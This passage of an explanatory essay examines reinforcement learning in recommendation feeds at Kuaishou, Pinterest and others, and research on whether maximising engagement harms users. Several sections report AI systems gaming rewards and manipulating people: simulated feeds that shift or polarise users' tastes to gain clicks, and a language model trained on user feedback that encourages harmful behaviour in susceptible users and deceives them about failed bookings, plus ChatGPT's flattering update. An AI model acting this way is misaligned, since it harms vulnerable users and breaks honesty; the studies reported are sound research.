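A user's return is a difficult reward to learn from because it comes only once a session, often hours late, and depends on the user's day as much as on the feed. Cai and colleagues compensate by dividing the time until each return by the time they would have predicted, and by training separate policies for very active and less active users. They also add an immediate reward, which is the seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, so a like counts the same as one second of viewing.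 The training objective gives the return part and the immediate part a weight of 1 each. However, the return part is a ratio capped at 3, while the immediate part counts every second watched, so viewing time would have most of the influence unless the engineers rescaled them.

In the live test, the comparison group had weights from a standard search method that does not plan ahead. The difference between the groups grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply until about day 100 and then levelled off, so a two-week test would have missed most of it. By then the new policy had raised the number of times people opened the app by 0.45 per cent, daily users by 0.2 per cent and next-day retention by 0.053 percentage points or per cent (the authors do not say which). Someone who opened the app ten times a day would open it about one extra time every three weeks. Kuaishou had more than 300 million daily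 users according to *KuaiRand* (2022), a description of a public dataset from the app, so 0.2 per cent is more than 600,000 people.

The live test combined several changes, but a simulation in the same paper isolates the effect of the discount factor, γ, which sets how much weight the system gives to future rewards. With γ at 0, simulated users returned after 2.001 days on average. Raising γ to 0.9 brought them back after 1.961 days, 2 per cent sooner. Adding the techniques for handling noise, delay and different kinds of users had a larger effect, cutting the average to 1.892 days.

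Kuaishou has since used the approach for other rewards. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) rewards repeated contact between a user and a particular creator, including clicks, views of a certain length, follows and paid gifts. The policy multiplies the existing ranking score by a factor that raises or lowers it. On the live-stream feed of Kwai, Kuaishou's app for other countries, revenue rose by 38.64 per cent, with a plausible range of 13 to 60 per cent. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, the version trained on watch time had much smaller effects. Watch time rose by 0.131 per cent, daily use of the app by 0.083 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. *KuaiRand* puts average use at 128 minutes a day, so the gain in daily use is about six seconds.

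Kwai also uses reinforcement learning to decide when a live stream should interrupt the videos. In a five-day test, *Supervised Learning-enhanced Multi-Group Actor Critic for Live Stream Allocation in Feed* (2024) compared several policies with one that inserted a live stream at every request. Constant insertion greatly increased live viewing but reduced total app use and retention. The proposed policy increased live viewing while doing better on both other measures. A feed that optimises for long-term use may thus withhold content that would increase viewing immediately, if showing it would make people leave.

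### Saves, and the viewing that comes with them

On Pinterest, where people collect pictures and videos, RecoMind sets the reward for each video to the predicted probability that the user will save it, with a discount factor of 0.75. Ben Ayed and colleagues tested the policy on a video feed with 40 million users, against a ranker that sorted videos by their predicted chance of being saved. Saves rose by 3.69 per cent. Videos watched rose by 8.85 per cent, and videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 per cent, although watching earned no reward.

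Summing rewards over a session explains at least part of this. Suppose every video has a 0.02 chance of a save, and each later video counts 0.75 times as much as the one before. A user who leaves after two videos contributes 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.035, while one who keeps going contributes up to 0.08. To match that in two videos, the feed would need to more than double the chance of a save. Choosing videos after which people stay may well be easier. Summing any reward over a session therefore creates an incentive to prolong the session, even if the reward for each item has nothing to do with time.

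The gains are large for this field, but the baseline was easy to beat because it considered only saves, whereas a normal feed weighs many predicted responses against each other. The gains would probably have been smaller against a full scoring formula.

A year later, other Pinterest engineers optimised for long-term engagement without reinforcement learning. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, consider methods such as the policy gradient too hard to train and deploy across the company's different feeds. They first looked for behaviour within a session that predicted more frequent use in later weeks, and found that saves and long chains of related pictures did. Skimming many topics predicted less frequent use once the team adjusted for how many pictures a person had seen, although it had seemed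 to predict more before the adjustment.

They turned these findings into labels for ordinary supervised models. One label gives a picture credit for saves, downloads and screenshots that the user makes later in the same session, with less credit for later ones. Another reduces the credit if the user opens the picture and leaves it almost at once. A third rewards pictures outside the user's established interests that get a response. The ranking model predicts these labels alongside the immediate responses, and the scoring formula can weight them like any others.

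| Label added to Pinterest's home feed | Sessions with a meaningful action | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for views abandoned at once | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Response outside established interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The first of these also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1 per cent. The penalty initially counted any opening shorter than one second as a failure, and the home feed's overall figures improved. Over a longer period, however, engagement and retention fell among less active users, because a short look means something different for them. Pinterest's engineers cut the limit to half a second for that group, and the decline did not recur. The final version of the penalty raised time spent by 0.46 per cent among the most active users and 0.24 per cent among the others.

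Wang and colleagues also report that people return about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. Keen users could have longer sessions and return sooner whatever the feed showed them. The company nevertheless treats longer sessions and quicker returns as signs of long-term value.

### Recommenders that write their suggestions

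Since 2025 several companies have rebuilt parts of their feeds on the design of language models and adopted reinforcement learning as part of the change. Kuaishou's OneRec is the best documented of these systems. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), each video gets a three-part code that runs from broad to specific. The model generates codes from a user's history, as a chatbot generates words, and the app looks up the matching videos.

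The model first learns to reproduce what users watched in the old feed, which alone would make it no better than the system that chose those videos. In a later stage, the engineers discard the half of the sessions with the shortest playing time, so the model learns to favour long viewing before any reinforcement learning. Then the model generates 512 suggestions for each of 1 per cent of the users in that data. A separate reward model scores every suggestion, and training makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If three suggestions score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes less likely, the second stays roughly as likely as before, and the third becomes more likely.

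OneRec's main reward is a score from a network trained to combine clicks, long views, likes and other responses into one number for each user and video. A smaller reward goes to codes that match a real video. Neither reward counts the next video or the next visit. So although OneRec uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, it optimises only the immediate reward, as a bandit does, and its discount factor γ is effectively 0.

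Other tests help show how much the tuning adds. The first *OneRec* paper (February 2025) tested the model with and without a step that tunes it towards preferred suggestions. *GenRec* (2026) made the same comparison for reinforcement learning on the home page of JD, a Chinese online shop. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) tested a common tuning method and a revised one, in different periods and against different controls.

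| Source | Version tested | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OneRec* | Without preference tuning | Watch time | +1.21% |
| *OneRec* | With preference tuning | Watch time | +1.68% |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | With reinforcement learning | Time in the main app | +0.01% |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | The same, with the reward model choosing among suggestions | Time in the main app | +0.54% |
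| *GenRec* | Without reinforcement learning | Clicks | +8.5% |
| *GenRec* | With reinforcement learning | Clicks | +9.5% |
| *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* | Common method | Dwell time | +0.01%, not significant |
| *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* | Revised method | Dwell time | +0.23% |

At JD, most of the improvement came from the new supervised model, and about a tenth came from reinforcement learning. At Kuaishou, the model with reinforcement learning only matched the older system. Adding a step in which the reward model picked the best suggestions raised app time by 0.54 per cent, or about 42 seconds on 128 minutes of daily use. The reward model is a supervised predictor of engagement, so much of the gain came from ranking by predicted engagement. On Kuaishou Lite, a slimmer version of the app,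 the same step increased the gain from 0.06 to 1.24 per cent.

The common tuning method improved some of its reward model's scores but hardly changed users' behaviour. A reward model predicts users' reactions imperfectly, and training can exploit its errors. Kuaishou tried to rely less on the reward model in its next version. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares rewards from a reward model with rewards based on users' actual reactions. Both increased app time and interactions such as likes, but the reward model increased interactions more, while actual reactions had a larger effect on app time, which the report calls "the most important metric". The second version raised app time by 0.467 per cent over the first in the main app and 0.741 per cent in Kuaishou Lite, although a new network design accounts for part of that.

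### How much of the feed runs on it

Reinforcement learning is in production. YouTube ran its candidate system live, Kuaishou launched the retention policy to the whole app, and JD has fully deployed GenRec. But most of these feeds still rely mainly on supervised models, which reinforcement learning adjusts or supplements. The supervised models supply the eight predictions that Kuaishou's retention policy weighs, the score that its creator policy multiplies, and both the reward and the starting point for RecoMind. OneRec handled about a quarter of Kuaishou's requests in mid-2025. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that, a year later, a system of this kind supplied the candidates for 57 per cent of what users saw on Kwai in Brazil, but separate ranking stages still ordered them. It also reports a 0.37 per cent rise in usage time from adding specialised parts to the candidate model, with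 the same ranking stages in both groups.

The public record is richest for Kuaishou and Pinterest, whose engineers publish often. The two YouTube papers are seven or more years old, and neither lists the components of its reward. Ie and colleagues cite a 2018 account of reinforcement learning in several applications at Facebook, but that account does not show that reinforcement learning ranks the main feed today. Companies also choose which tests to publish, and they have little reason to describe one that raised viewing time and upset users. To know how far ahead a particular feed optimises, an outsider would need its current reward, its discount factor and the share of the feed that the policy controls. No company in these papers gives all three for its current feed.

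None of these tests measured dependency. The engineers counted minutes, clicks, saves, app openings and returns, and they don't report asking users about loss of control, distress or harm to daily life. Nearly all the results are also averages over very large groups. On an app that people use for 128 minutes a day, a rise of 0.1 per cent could mean that everyone watches for about eight seconds longer, or that one user in a thousand has doubled their time to more than four hours.

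## Can a system that maximises engagement make its users worse off?

The tests at YouTube, Kuaishou and Pinterest show that engineers can increase viewing and return visits. To conclude that users benefit, we have to assume that people choose what is best for them, so longer use means a better feed. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. Most people can remember an evening when they spent longer on a feed than was good for them. Researchers have tried to work out when a ranking system would encourage this.

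### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has emptied the bowl may want more chips, or may wish the host would move it. A host who takes eating as proof of enjoyment refills it either way. Like the host, the company in their model tries to make users as happy as possible but can observe only their behaviour, so the harm the paper describes doesn't depend on advertising or greed.

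The model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and the model treats its judgement as the user's real interest. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after food that makes people want another bite.

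Suppose system 2 would leave whenever it is in control, and that it loses 0.1 on each item, the value of what the user could have done instead. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on, so the average session is 1/(1 − p) items. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the average session from 2 items to 10 and increases the user's loss from 0.2 to 1.0, so engagement and the loss both grow fivefold.

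In the full model this user would never open the app, because system 2 also decides whether to visit and can foresee the loss. A visit has to offer it something. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore give each item an average value v̄ for as long as system 2 is interested, and a probability q that this interest survives to the next item. W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. Once system 2 has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but system 1 may keep the user watching. On average:

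session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the extra items that system 1 added. If welfare would be negative, the user stays away.

In one of their examples, moreish content is also more valuable to system 2, as a gripping story often is. The table uses their formulas with W = 1, q = 0.75 and v̄ = 3 + p.

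| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Some moreishness (p) is good for this user, but above p = 0.5, sessions keep getting longer while welfare falls. A company that raised p for as long as sessions grew would end up at about 0.92, where a session lasts nearly 16 items and leaves the user no better off than staying away. Any further increase would make the user quit abruptly, which the company could not predict from session lengths alone. Kleinberg and colleagues use this result to explain why someone who spends hours on an app may suddenly delete it.

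The model counts only system 2's view of what is worthwhile, which is a modelling choice. A tired person who enjoys an hour of silly videos and disapproves of it the next morning has arguably lost nothing. The case for harm is stronger when the person wants to stop while still watching.

### When more engagement means more welfare

If nothing appeals to system 1 and every item has the same value, longer sessions mean happier users, because people stay only while they are interested. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the longest sessions can differ from the best feed for users only if its content is more moreish, or if it holds system 2's interest for longer while each item is worth less.

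Ranking by engagement can leave even a user with perfect self-control worse off than another ranking would. Suppose a woman wants to mend a tap, and the time she spends on each video is worth 1 to her. Concise videos are worth 3 each, and after each one there is a 0.5 chance that she needs another. Videos in a drawn-out series are worth 1.5 each, with a 0.8 chance that she needs another. On average, she would watch 2 concise videos for a net benefit of 4, or 5 videos from the series for a net benefit of 2.5. Ranking by session length favours the series.

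Kleinberg and colleagues also work out how much users can lose when a company maximises engagement. If no content has a moreishness above α, and the value of every item is within β of some typical value v₀, the loss in welfare is at most:

2β × (session length in the best feed for users) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

In one example, the best feed has 5 items per session and a welfare of 5, v₀ is 2 and W is 1. When α and β are both 0.05, maximising engagement lowers the user's welfare by at most about 0.6. If α rises to 0.5, the loss could be as much as 2.55, about half the benefit of visiting.

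Engagement is therefore a good guide when content is hardly moreish and fairly uniform in value. A company could check the first condition by inserting a break into the feed, which gives system 2 a chance to take over. If many people leave at the break, they had probably been staying on impulse.

### Systems that change their users

Users in that model have fixed tastes, but a feed could also gain engagement by changing what people like. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that software rewarded for predicting clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making users easier to predict. Engineers usually intend only the first. A system with a discount factor of 0 counts only immediate reward, so it should have no incentive to change its users, because the change would increase its reward only later.

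The researchers checked this with a simple game in which software chooses each round whether to cooperate. Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. Software trained only on the current round should not cooperate, and under a standard training method it didn't. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the software often learned to cooperate, because copies that happened to cooperate scored better and were kept. This selection restored the long-term incentive that the discount factor of 0 was supposed to remove.

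They repeated the comparison on a toy news feed. They assumed that showing people a topic always increases their interest in it, and that people return more often if they like the top article. Tastes therefore drifted under any ranking. But with selection among 20 copies, the software became accurate at predicting clicks sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience also narrowed sooner towards a single type of user. The researchers tried to prevent these effects by rotating the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news feed.

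A/B tests could lead a company to choose versions of a feed that change users in profitable ways, if the tests run long enough for the benefit to appear in the results. Krueger and colleagues did not test this on a real feed.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such changes might harm users. The researchers represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle, with everyone starting near 130 degrees. They assumed that people gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect to be shown. They also made choices more predictable around 80 and 270 degrees, so that a feed could gain engagement by moving users there.

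They then compared a policy that considered only the next choice with a reinforcement-learning policy that maximised engagement over a whole sequence. They scored the chosen items by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have formed with random recommendations.

| Policy | Engagement (current tastes) | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under a random feed |
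|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Looking ahead increased engagement by 31 per cent, but the items had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. Training on all three scores largely solved this problem but reduced engagement by 30 per cent compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, so a company that sells advertising has a reason not to do it.

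Carroll and colleagues say they designed the simulation so that a reinforcement-learning system would have something to exploit. The standard of harm is also debatable, because discovering gardening through a feed changes a person's tastes too, and a feed that kept everyone's tastes fixed would be a poor one. The random feed is meant to show how tastes would develop without a recommender, but nobody knows whether people would prefer the tastes they developed with it.

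In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define "user tampering" without judging tastes. A system exploits it by making a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if its recommendations did not affect users' later preferences. In their simulation, software made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on posts from their own, citing studies of political polarisation on social media. They also capped the chance of a click at 0.75.

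A strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing one. If those chances stayed the same, thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks. Suppose instead that the user first saw ten right-wing posts, and that these raised the chance of clicking on a left-wing post to the cap of 0.75. The ten right-wing posts would bring 1 click and the twenty left-wing posts that followed would bring 15, making 16 in total.

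The software learned a plan of this kind. It spent about the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on, then mostly showed posts from the other side until halfway through, and spent the second half on posts the user agreed with. It did this to left-wing and right-wing users, but not to centrists, because it could not polarise them. It also used the plan on kinds of partisan users that were not in its training.

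However, a crude rule earned about as many clicks by recommending posts at random for the first ten turns and then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to tampering when a safer policy would have done about as well. The result also suggests that tampering added few clicks, even in a simulation designed to make it possible.

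In all three simulations, the researchers decided in advance how recommendations would change people. Their results show that learning software can discover and use such an effect without being told to, but not that real tastes respond as strongly or that a real feed could detect the response. Kuaishou's retention policy took about three months to produce a small rise in app openings, which suggests that the effects of single recommendations on later behaviour are weak and hard to learn from. The simulations also concern tastes and opinions rather than people's control over their use. A feed could in principle strengthen the habit of opening the app in the same way, but none of these researchers modelled that, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work.

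### Finding susceptible users

A feed that suits most people could still harm a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with chatbots instead of feeds in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to earn approval from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drug use or theft. The researchers made 2 per cent of the users approve when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and gave this group backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

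The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could distinguish these users from others even when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

The remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the data. In a setting where bookings failed, this stopped the chatbot from telling users their booking had gone through, but the chatbot learned to talk them out of booking instead.

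This is good evidence that training on feedback can lead a system to target a small susceptible group, and that averages can hide this. A feed has a long record of each user's behaviour, and its engineers mostly judge it by averages. But most feeds choose among existing posts, while a chatbot can compose any sentence. The researchers also decided which users would reward harmful replies, so the experiment cannot show how common such people are. It also did not test long-term planning, because training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to add much harm.

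A related problem later appeared with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The episode supports the concern about rewarding approval, but it doesn't show that the model targeted susceptible people.

### Companies that choose how addictive to be

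The harm described so far has been a side effect of training or of misreading users. Economists have also studied companies that deliberately trade quality for attention. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, define a more addictive service as one that is worth less to join but makes each extra minute more tempting once a user has joined. Users in their model understand this and join only if they expect to benefit overall.

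One benefit formula that fits their assumptions is 1 − e^−(a − d), where a is hours of use and d is addictiveness. Suppose lost time subtracts 0.2 from this benefit for each hour of use. The user stops when another moment would add less than it subtracts, which happens after 1.61 + d hours. With no addictiveness, the user spends 1.61 hours and gets a net benefit of 0.48. A company without competitors can raise d to 2.39, where the user spends 4 hours and gets no net benefit. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the most profitable service leaves the user only just willing to use it.

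When services compete, an unhappy user can go elsewhere. Ichihashi and Kim find that competition helps when people have attention to spare but can make things worse when attention is scarce. Suppose the same user has only two hours to divide between two identical services. Without addictiveness, each service gets one hour and the user's net benefit is 0.86. If one company raises d to 0.5, it takes a quarter of an hour from its rival. If the rival does the same, each is back to one hour, but the user's net benefit has fallen to 0.39.

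A limit on use can remove the incentive to make a service addictive. If a rule capped the first user at 1.61 hours, the company without competitors would gain nothing from addictiveness, and the user would keep the benefit of 0.48. Charging a fixed price instead of selling attention also removes that incentive, although users can sometimes be better off with competing free services.

These results show what companies would have an incentive to do, but Ichihashi and Kim do not measure whether any company does it. The model fits people who know they will give in to an app once it is on their phone, so their main defence is to stay off it altogether. Ichihashi and Kim write that the model doesn't suit people who can join a service and then use it with care.

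### Products that people use and wish did not exist

People can also be worse off without any lapse of self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that a popular product can harm people who don't use it. A student who quits TikTok while friends stay on it misses what they are talking about, but would miss much less if everyone quit. The researchers tested the idea on more than 1,000 American college students, using real payments designed so that students gained nothing by misstating how much they valued access.

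The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the average values for four weeks of TikTok.

| Situation | Average value of access |
|---|---|
| Everyone else keeps using TikTok | $55 |
| Fewer other people use it | $39 |
| The whole campus gives it up, current users' view | −$24 |
| The whole campus gives it up, non-users' views included | −$43 |

Users would need to be paid $55 to give up TikTok while other students kept using it, but on average they would pay $24 to have everyone on campus, themselves included, give it up. Part of the $55 is compensation for being left out, a harm that TikTok's popularity creates. The usual measure of consumer benefit counts the full $55 as a benefit, which implies that TikTok makes students better off. Results for Instagram were similar.

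College students may be unusually exposed to this trap because so many of their friends are in one place and use the same apps. The averages also include people who would be sorry to lose TikTok. The experiment did not vary the ranking, and a chronological feed could create the same trap if enough friends used it. These figures are therefore evidence against treating use as proof of benefit, but they provide little evidence about what engagement-based ranking adds.

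### Does rewarding return protect users?

The main reply to these concerns is that companies also want users to come back. People who regret a visit should return less often, so a system that rewards retention should learn to avoid whatever they regretted. Kwai's live-stream policy gives this some support, because it held back interruptions that would have reduced retention.

The reply also works well in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, as long as the company counts people who stay away. In one example, they vary the value of users' other activities (W) evenly between 0.5 and 1, set q at 0.5 and let each item's value rise from 1 to 1.7 as moreishness increases. Their formulas then give these results:

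| Moreishness (p) | Share of people who visit | Items per visitor | Items per person | Welfare per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 38% | 4.3 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

Here, a company that looked only at the people who visit would keep increasing moreishness, because their sessions keep getting longer as it rises. A company that counted total use across everyone, including those who stay away, would stop at about 0.4, where users have most of the welfare available to them.

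It does so because system 2 decides on every visit and knows what the visit will be worth. Compulsive use breaks that condition. Suppose the user who loses 1.0 in each ten-item session opens the app seven times a day without thinking, prompted by boredom or a notification. She loses 7 a day, but the company's records show a loyal user who returns often. Training that rewards short gaps between sessions, as Kuaishou's does, would count her as a success. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a friend shares a video elsewhere and the user starts watching before system 2 can refuse.

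Aggregate figures can hide users who are worse off, whether they leave or stay. Suppose 100 people each open an app five times a day. After a change in ranking, four of them regret their visits and quit, while five others begin to open it compulsively, ten times a day. Total openings rise from 500 to 505, so a company that counts openings would keep the change. If it counted daily users, it would notice the four who left but not the five who are now worse off, because they still open the app every day.

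Students in the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe return because they would be worse off if they alone left, even if they would rather nobody used the app. Retention also rises if heavy use crowds out friends and hobbies, because people with less else to do have less reason to stay away. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, the 4 per cent who still visit at the highest level of moreishness are those whose other activities are worth least to them.

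Rewarding retention therefore protects people who can notice that a feed is bad for them and leave. It gives much less protection to people who have lost control over opening the app, and may harm them. A satisfied user and a compulsive one can have the same record of visits, so a company would need to ask them what they want, as researchers have since done with Twitter users.

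## What makes people keep scrolling?

The chance that a user moves on to the next item without deciding to depends on the content, the person and the app, though Kleinberg and colleagues' model includes only the content. Someone who has often found a good video after several dull ones has learned to keep scrolling, and a video that starts automatically gives her no pause in which to stop. Psychologists explain the learning through reinforcement and habit.

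### Reinforcement and habit

Reinforcement is learning in which a rewarding result makes a person or animal repeat whatever came before it. A reinforcement schedule is the rule for which responses are rewarded. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner catalogued these schedules in the 1950s, largely by giving pigeons grain for pecking a disc, and four kinds became standard.

| Schedule | What earns the reward | Example |
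|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A set number of responses | A café's tenth coffee free |
| Variable ratio | A number of responses that keeps changing | A slot machine |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | Checking for post that comes at noon |
| Variable interval | The first response after a time that keeps changing | Checking for a reply to a message |

On a ratio schedule, responding faster brings more rewards. If one video in five is good, 100 swipes bring about 20 good videos and 200 bring about 40. On an interval schedule, extra responses bring almost no extra rewards. If a post gets two replies an hour, someone who checks once an hour finds both, and someone who checks sixty times finds the same two, only sooner. Animals therefore respond fastest on variable-ratio schedules, and more slowly but steadily on variable-interval ones. On both, they keep responding long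 after the rewards stop, because they are used to long runs without a reward.

A habit forms when someone repeats a behaviour in the same setting until the setting alone triggers it. Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010) asked 96 volunteers to eat, drink or do something healthy after the same daily cue, such as breakfast, and to rate how automatic it felt. The ratings typically took 66 days to level off, though estimates for individuals ran from 18 to 254 days. Someone who opens an app ten times a day repeats the behaviour far more often than these volunteers did.

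A habit can continue after it stops being rewarding. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as the fresh, although they disliked it. If people stay on a feed because good videos or likes reinforce scrolling, use should fall fairly soon after those rewards decline. Habitual use should instead continue for a while without the rewards, and removing the cue should reduce it more than removing the rewards would.

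### What likes do to the people who receive them

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether likes reinforce posting. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums, one each for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They compared posting to pressing the lever in a Skinner box, a cage where an animal can work for food whenever it chooses.

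In their model, a person deciding when to post again balances two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, and waiting means missing the likes that another post would have brought. A simple version of such a model is:

cost of waiting τ days = C/τ + R̄τ

The best gap between posts, in days, is τ = √(C/R̄), where C is the effort of posting and R̄ is the average daily reward the person has come to expect. If C is 8 and R̄ is 2, the best gap is two days. If R̄ rises to 8, the best gap falls to one day. People who have been getting more likes should therefore post sooner.

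When an Instagram user's estimated reward rate was high, the gap before their next post was about 18 per cent shorter than when it was low, a difference of about eight hours. A 1 per cent rise in the reward rate was associated with a gap 0.34 per cent shorter on Instagram and 0.18 to 0.41 per cent shorter on the forums. Under the square-root rule, the gap would be about 0.5 per cent shorter. For about 70 per cent of Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes made no difference.

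These are correlations, and something other than likes may explain them. For example, a person on a good holiday may have both better pictures and more of them to post. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 176 people, who could post amusing pictures as often as they wished for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. People waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. Likes therefore affect posting, but the effect was modest even though the average number of likes more than tripled.

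Most people scroll far more than they post. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, measured how likes, retweets and replies affect the total time people spend on Twitter. Their experiment covered 4.9 million users who posted during two weeks of September 2021. For a randomly chosen third of them, Twitter multiplied the ranking score of their posts by 16, so other users saw them more often. These users did not know about the boost and saw only the responses.

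In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted users spent about six minutes more on Twitter than the others, an increase of 1 per cent on a base of 589 minutes, or 26 seconds a day. The boost was also very uneven. Boosted users received 724 likes, retweets and replies on average and the others 269, but the median in both groups was eight, so many people whose posts Twitter pushed up the feed got hardly any more response than usual.

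The researchers then used machine learning to predict how much time one extra response would add, based on a user's earlier activity, followers and country. The average was about 8 seconds and the median about 7. The estimate was more than two minutes for the most responsive 1 per cent and negative for at least a quarter of users. These figures are predictions for users with similar records, so they are less certain than the six-minute difference. Simply dividing the six extra minutes by the 456 extra responses gives less than one second per response. This is probably lower because popular accounts received most of the extra responses and each one had little effect on them.

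The most responsive users were not the heaviest. They tended to have older accounts and more followers but to visit on fewer days, which suggests people who had drifted away and came back when somebody noticed them. Mummalaneni and colleagues propose that a feed could make use of this:

ranking score = predicted engagement × (1 + λ × minutes one more response would add to the author's use)

The company would choose λ. At 0.5, a post by a typical member of the most responsive 1 per cent would score about twice as high as an equally engaging post by the median user (1 + 0.5 × 2.36 = 2.18, against 1.06). The feed would then direct more attention to users who respond to it by staying on the app. The paper presents this as an option for platforms and does not report that Twitter adopted it.

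### Is a feed like a slot machine?

Swiping through videos resembles a variable-ratio schedule, since any swipe may bring a good one. Checking for likes or messages is less like gambling and closer to a variable-interval schedule, because they arrive at unpredictable times and checking more often doesn't make them come sooner.

The comparison also includes the claim that unpredictability itself keeps people going, which the experiments on likes do not test. Lindström and colleagues changed the average number of likes between the two halves of the session, but the number was equally unpredictable in both, varying over a range of nine. To isolate unpredictability, researchers would have to show two groups videos that were equally good on average, with the good ones at regular intervals for one group and at random for the other. In *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form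 video use*, whose literature search ended in October 2026, Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026) call the role of intermittent reward in short video incompletely tested. They write that existing research often fails to separate unpredictability from novelty, video quality and the feed's adaptation to the user.

That adaptation is also the weakest point of the comparison with slot machines. A slot machine pays out at the same rate whoever plays it, while a feed learns what a user likes and gets better at providing it. A perfect ranking system would show the user a good video nearly every time, which would remove most of the uncertainty. If people stayed longer on such a feed, the slot machine comparison would be a poor explanation of why they kept scrolling.

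Popular accounts often say that each like delivers a "hit" of dopamine, a chemical nerve cells use to signal each other. In experiments on monkeys in the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine cells fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a light predicted the juice, the cells fired at the light instead. The signal followed surprise about reward more closely than pleasure, so a buzzing phone might produce a larger response than the message itself.

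There is little direct evidence of dopamine's role in social media use. Lindström and colleagues borrowed their model from a theory in which dopamine tracks the average reward rate, but they recorded only when people posted, and they write that their findings cannot settle what happens in the brain or whether heavy use is addictive. They cite brain scans in which likes activate much the same regions as food or money, but such scans usually track blood flow, which many things besides dopamine can change. For *Striatal dopamine synthesis capacity reflects smartphone social activity* (2021), Andrew Westbrook and colleagues scanned 22 healthy adults to measure their capacity to make dopamine, and logged their phone use. People who did a larger share of their tapping in social apps had a lower capacity in one part of the brain. The study was small and was not an experiment, so it cannot show whether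 the apps lowered that capacity or whether the difference was there first.

### What the design of an app can change

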